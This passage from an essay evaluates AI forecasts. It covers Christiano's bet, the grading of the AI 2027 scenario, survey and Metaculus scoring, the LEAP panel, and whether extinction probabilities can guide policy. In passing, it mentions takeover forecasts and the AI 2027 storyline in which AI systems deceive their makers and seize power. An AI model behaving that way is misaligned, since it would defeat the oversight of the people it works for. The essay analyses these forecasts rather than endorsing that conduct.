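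Christiano had also written down what a gold would do to his other forecasts. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. We can check this with the rule for indicators. If he gave gold 8%, then a result without gold had to lower his 25% to

(25% − 0.08 × 40%) / 0.92 = 23.7%

So he could expect many years of small reassurance and a small chance of a large shock, and he got the shock.

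We can't tell from this whether to believe Christiano or Yudkowsky about takeover. Christiano wrote that they could find no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days" and in which Yudkowsky thought something very unlikely. Christiano lost the bet, but that did not leave him on the calmer side. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's report on Anthropic, lists him as predicting a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

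### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story, with numbers, of AI progress from 2025 to 2027, in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence. AI takes over in one of its two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, so an uneventful 2027 would not by itself refute them.

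Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has graded the story against events. Some of the predictions for 2025 were precise:

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
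| Leading company's advantage over other US companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates from the quantitative predictions that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, what takes eight months in the scenario takes a year in reality. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate the result. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

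*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90% by August 2026. But the comparison no longer included the old predictions, among them the mid-2025 coding score, where the actual result had fallen far short of the forecast. The difference between the two estimates therefore doesn't show how much faster AI progress had become.

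The grading also measures pace rather than scoring probabilities, and it has no baseline, such as a simple extension of April 2025 trends. Some of the story's early statements described what AI was already like, and the AI Futures Project admits that one of them was "an easy one". The controversial part, in which AI systems deceive their makers and gain power, comes later in the story.

The forecasters' own dates moved later over 2025 and have since moved earlier. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of late 2029 for when companies would automate coding, and Eli Lifland had a median of early 2032. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

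Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At this milestone, which is harder to reach than automated coding, a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers alone. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%.

The main reason was METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at less than 4%. If a rival model had put it at 20%, the outcome would favor that model by at least 5 to 1. However, the outcome is itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a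 total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

We should expect people who respond to evidence to make large revisions in both directions, and a scorer can still grade each dated forecast separately. But the forecasts' condition has also changed. In August the AI Futures Project realised that its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for a government slowdown, so it made all later forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development, those forecasts will be void, and someone will have to judge how much slowing counts.

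### What AI can do and what follows from it

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of the 2025 AI Digest survey, which collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. The results can be used to compare errors about test scores with errors about AI's effects on the world. Most respondents were fairly new to AI, half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

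| Question | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
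| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good except the one for hacking, and two of the medians were almost exactly right. The forecasters predicted half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew 4.8-fold.

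The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, partway through the year, so nobody could score that forecast.

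*AI 2027* has a similarly mixed record. By its own assessment, its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey chosen to measure it. It also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the assessment found no sign of this. But its revenue forecast was close, so errors about effects don't all go in the same direction.

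AI capability can be measured clearly, and forecasters have years of data on it. They usually have less data on AI's effects, which depend on what customers, companies and governments decide. A takeover attempt depends on decisions like these, and also on how AI systems behave when nobody has told them to seek power. A good record of forecasting test scores is therefore evidence about capability, the part of the problem that causes least disagreement. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned forecasters gave nearly the same probability that AI would outperform people by 2100.

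People who expected machines to outperform humans before 2030 were about as accurate in the 2025 survey as those who expected this later. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on tests and still think machines are a long way from outperforming humans, if he thinks the tests leave out most of what matters.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus publishes a long record, which should make it the best place to look for skill on AI questions, but few of its questions are long-range. When one user examined the site's scores, only eight questions of any kind could be scored on a forecast made five years before they resolved. The number has presumably grown, but we would need many more to learn much about forecasts with a window that closes in 2044.

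A score also depends on when the scorer reads the forecast. Suppose a question stays open for two years, and the forecast stands at 30% for 23 months, then rises to 95% in the last month because the event is about to happen. The final forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025, but the average over the whole period is 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. To show foresight, Metaculus's record should be scored on forecasts made long before the answer became obvious. Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI moved back by two years, which is a reason to be cautious about its early forecasts.

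In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Because the same people answer throughout, the institute can track how each person's forecasts change and later compare them with events. In 2026 the panel returned for the first time to a first-round question about how much AI will affect society by 2040.

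Scoring forecasts from the panel, known as LEAP, will sometimes take judgement. In August and September 2025, for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. A proof found by AI alone would clearly count, but if mathematicians and AI worked on a proof together, somebody would have to decide whether the AI's help was substantial. The experts' estimates differed widely, so that decision could determine which of them had the better forecast.

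Another question, about the speed of AI progress, asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would answer 25% for "rapid" while believing that its probability is zero. The institute has corrected its report, as a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledged.

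### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and nothing similar enough to use instead. A physicist can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third way is to rely on the judgement of forecasters, which we trust in other fields because of their records, but no record can show skill at forecasting events that are very rare or have never happened. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification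 they could reasonably accept, and that an unsupported probability does not provide one.

The tournament's figures show how serious the measurement problem is. Superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and experts gave it 3%. A century without extinction would favour the superforecasters by 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03 to 1. We would need about 112 such centuries to reach 20 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

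The tournament gave no evidence that accurate short-range forecasters have better long-range judgement. Defenders of the estimates can still reasonably argue that skill on ordinary questions is some guide to skill on extraordinary ones, since checking evidence and avoiding overconfidence should help with both. But even if the link were strong, we would not know whether to raise or lower the estimates, because the accurate participants did not lean towards high or low ones.

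Forecasters can also break a rare event into less rare steps, as Carlsmith did. Some of those steps can be scored, and AI capability already has been. The results since 2022 are a reason to raise the probabilities of the early steps, especially in the superforecasters' version. They give almost no reason to change the probabilities of the later steps, which account for most of the difference between a small overall risk and a large one.

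Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold, and it happened. The *AI 2027* group's model gave the recent acceleration a chance of less than 4%, and METR's estimate implies that it happened too. These two surprises aren't enough to show that forecasters give unprecedented AI events probabilities that are too low, because people remember surprises, and the tournament's resolved questions also included many unlikely events that did not happen. To show that, someone has to collect every forecast of about 2% and count how many of the events happened. If the forecasters are well calibrated, about one in 50 should.

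Another reply is that governments can't avoid assuming some probability. A minister who refuses to use any estimate and does nothing acts as if the risk were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were very small, and object mainly to costly restrictions on AI development.

The tournament gives this position some support. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, but both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 more researchers, among the major risks. The decision to prioritize AI therefore doesn't depend on which group is right.

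For other decisions, the gap between the two groups' estimates matters. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and we measure its cost as a share of everything that extinction would destroy. The policy is worth up to 0.19% on the superforecasters' estimate and up to 1.5% on the experts'. Both estimates would therefore justify a cost of 0.1%, and neither would justify 2%. If the policy cost 1%, the government would have to decide which group to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would fully apply.

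This objection is weaker against Hinton's Newsnight forecast. He gave a takeover attempt a probability of 50%, and the sceptic gave it 5%. Both numbers are large enough that we wouldn't need centuries of evidence to tell them apart, and a failed attempt would leave plenty of people to score the forecasts. The lack of past cases still matters, because it leaves little to support either number.
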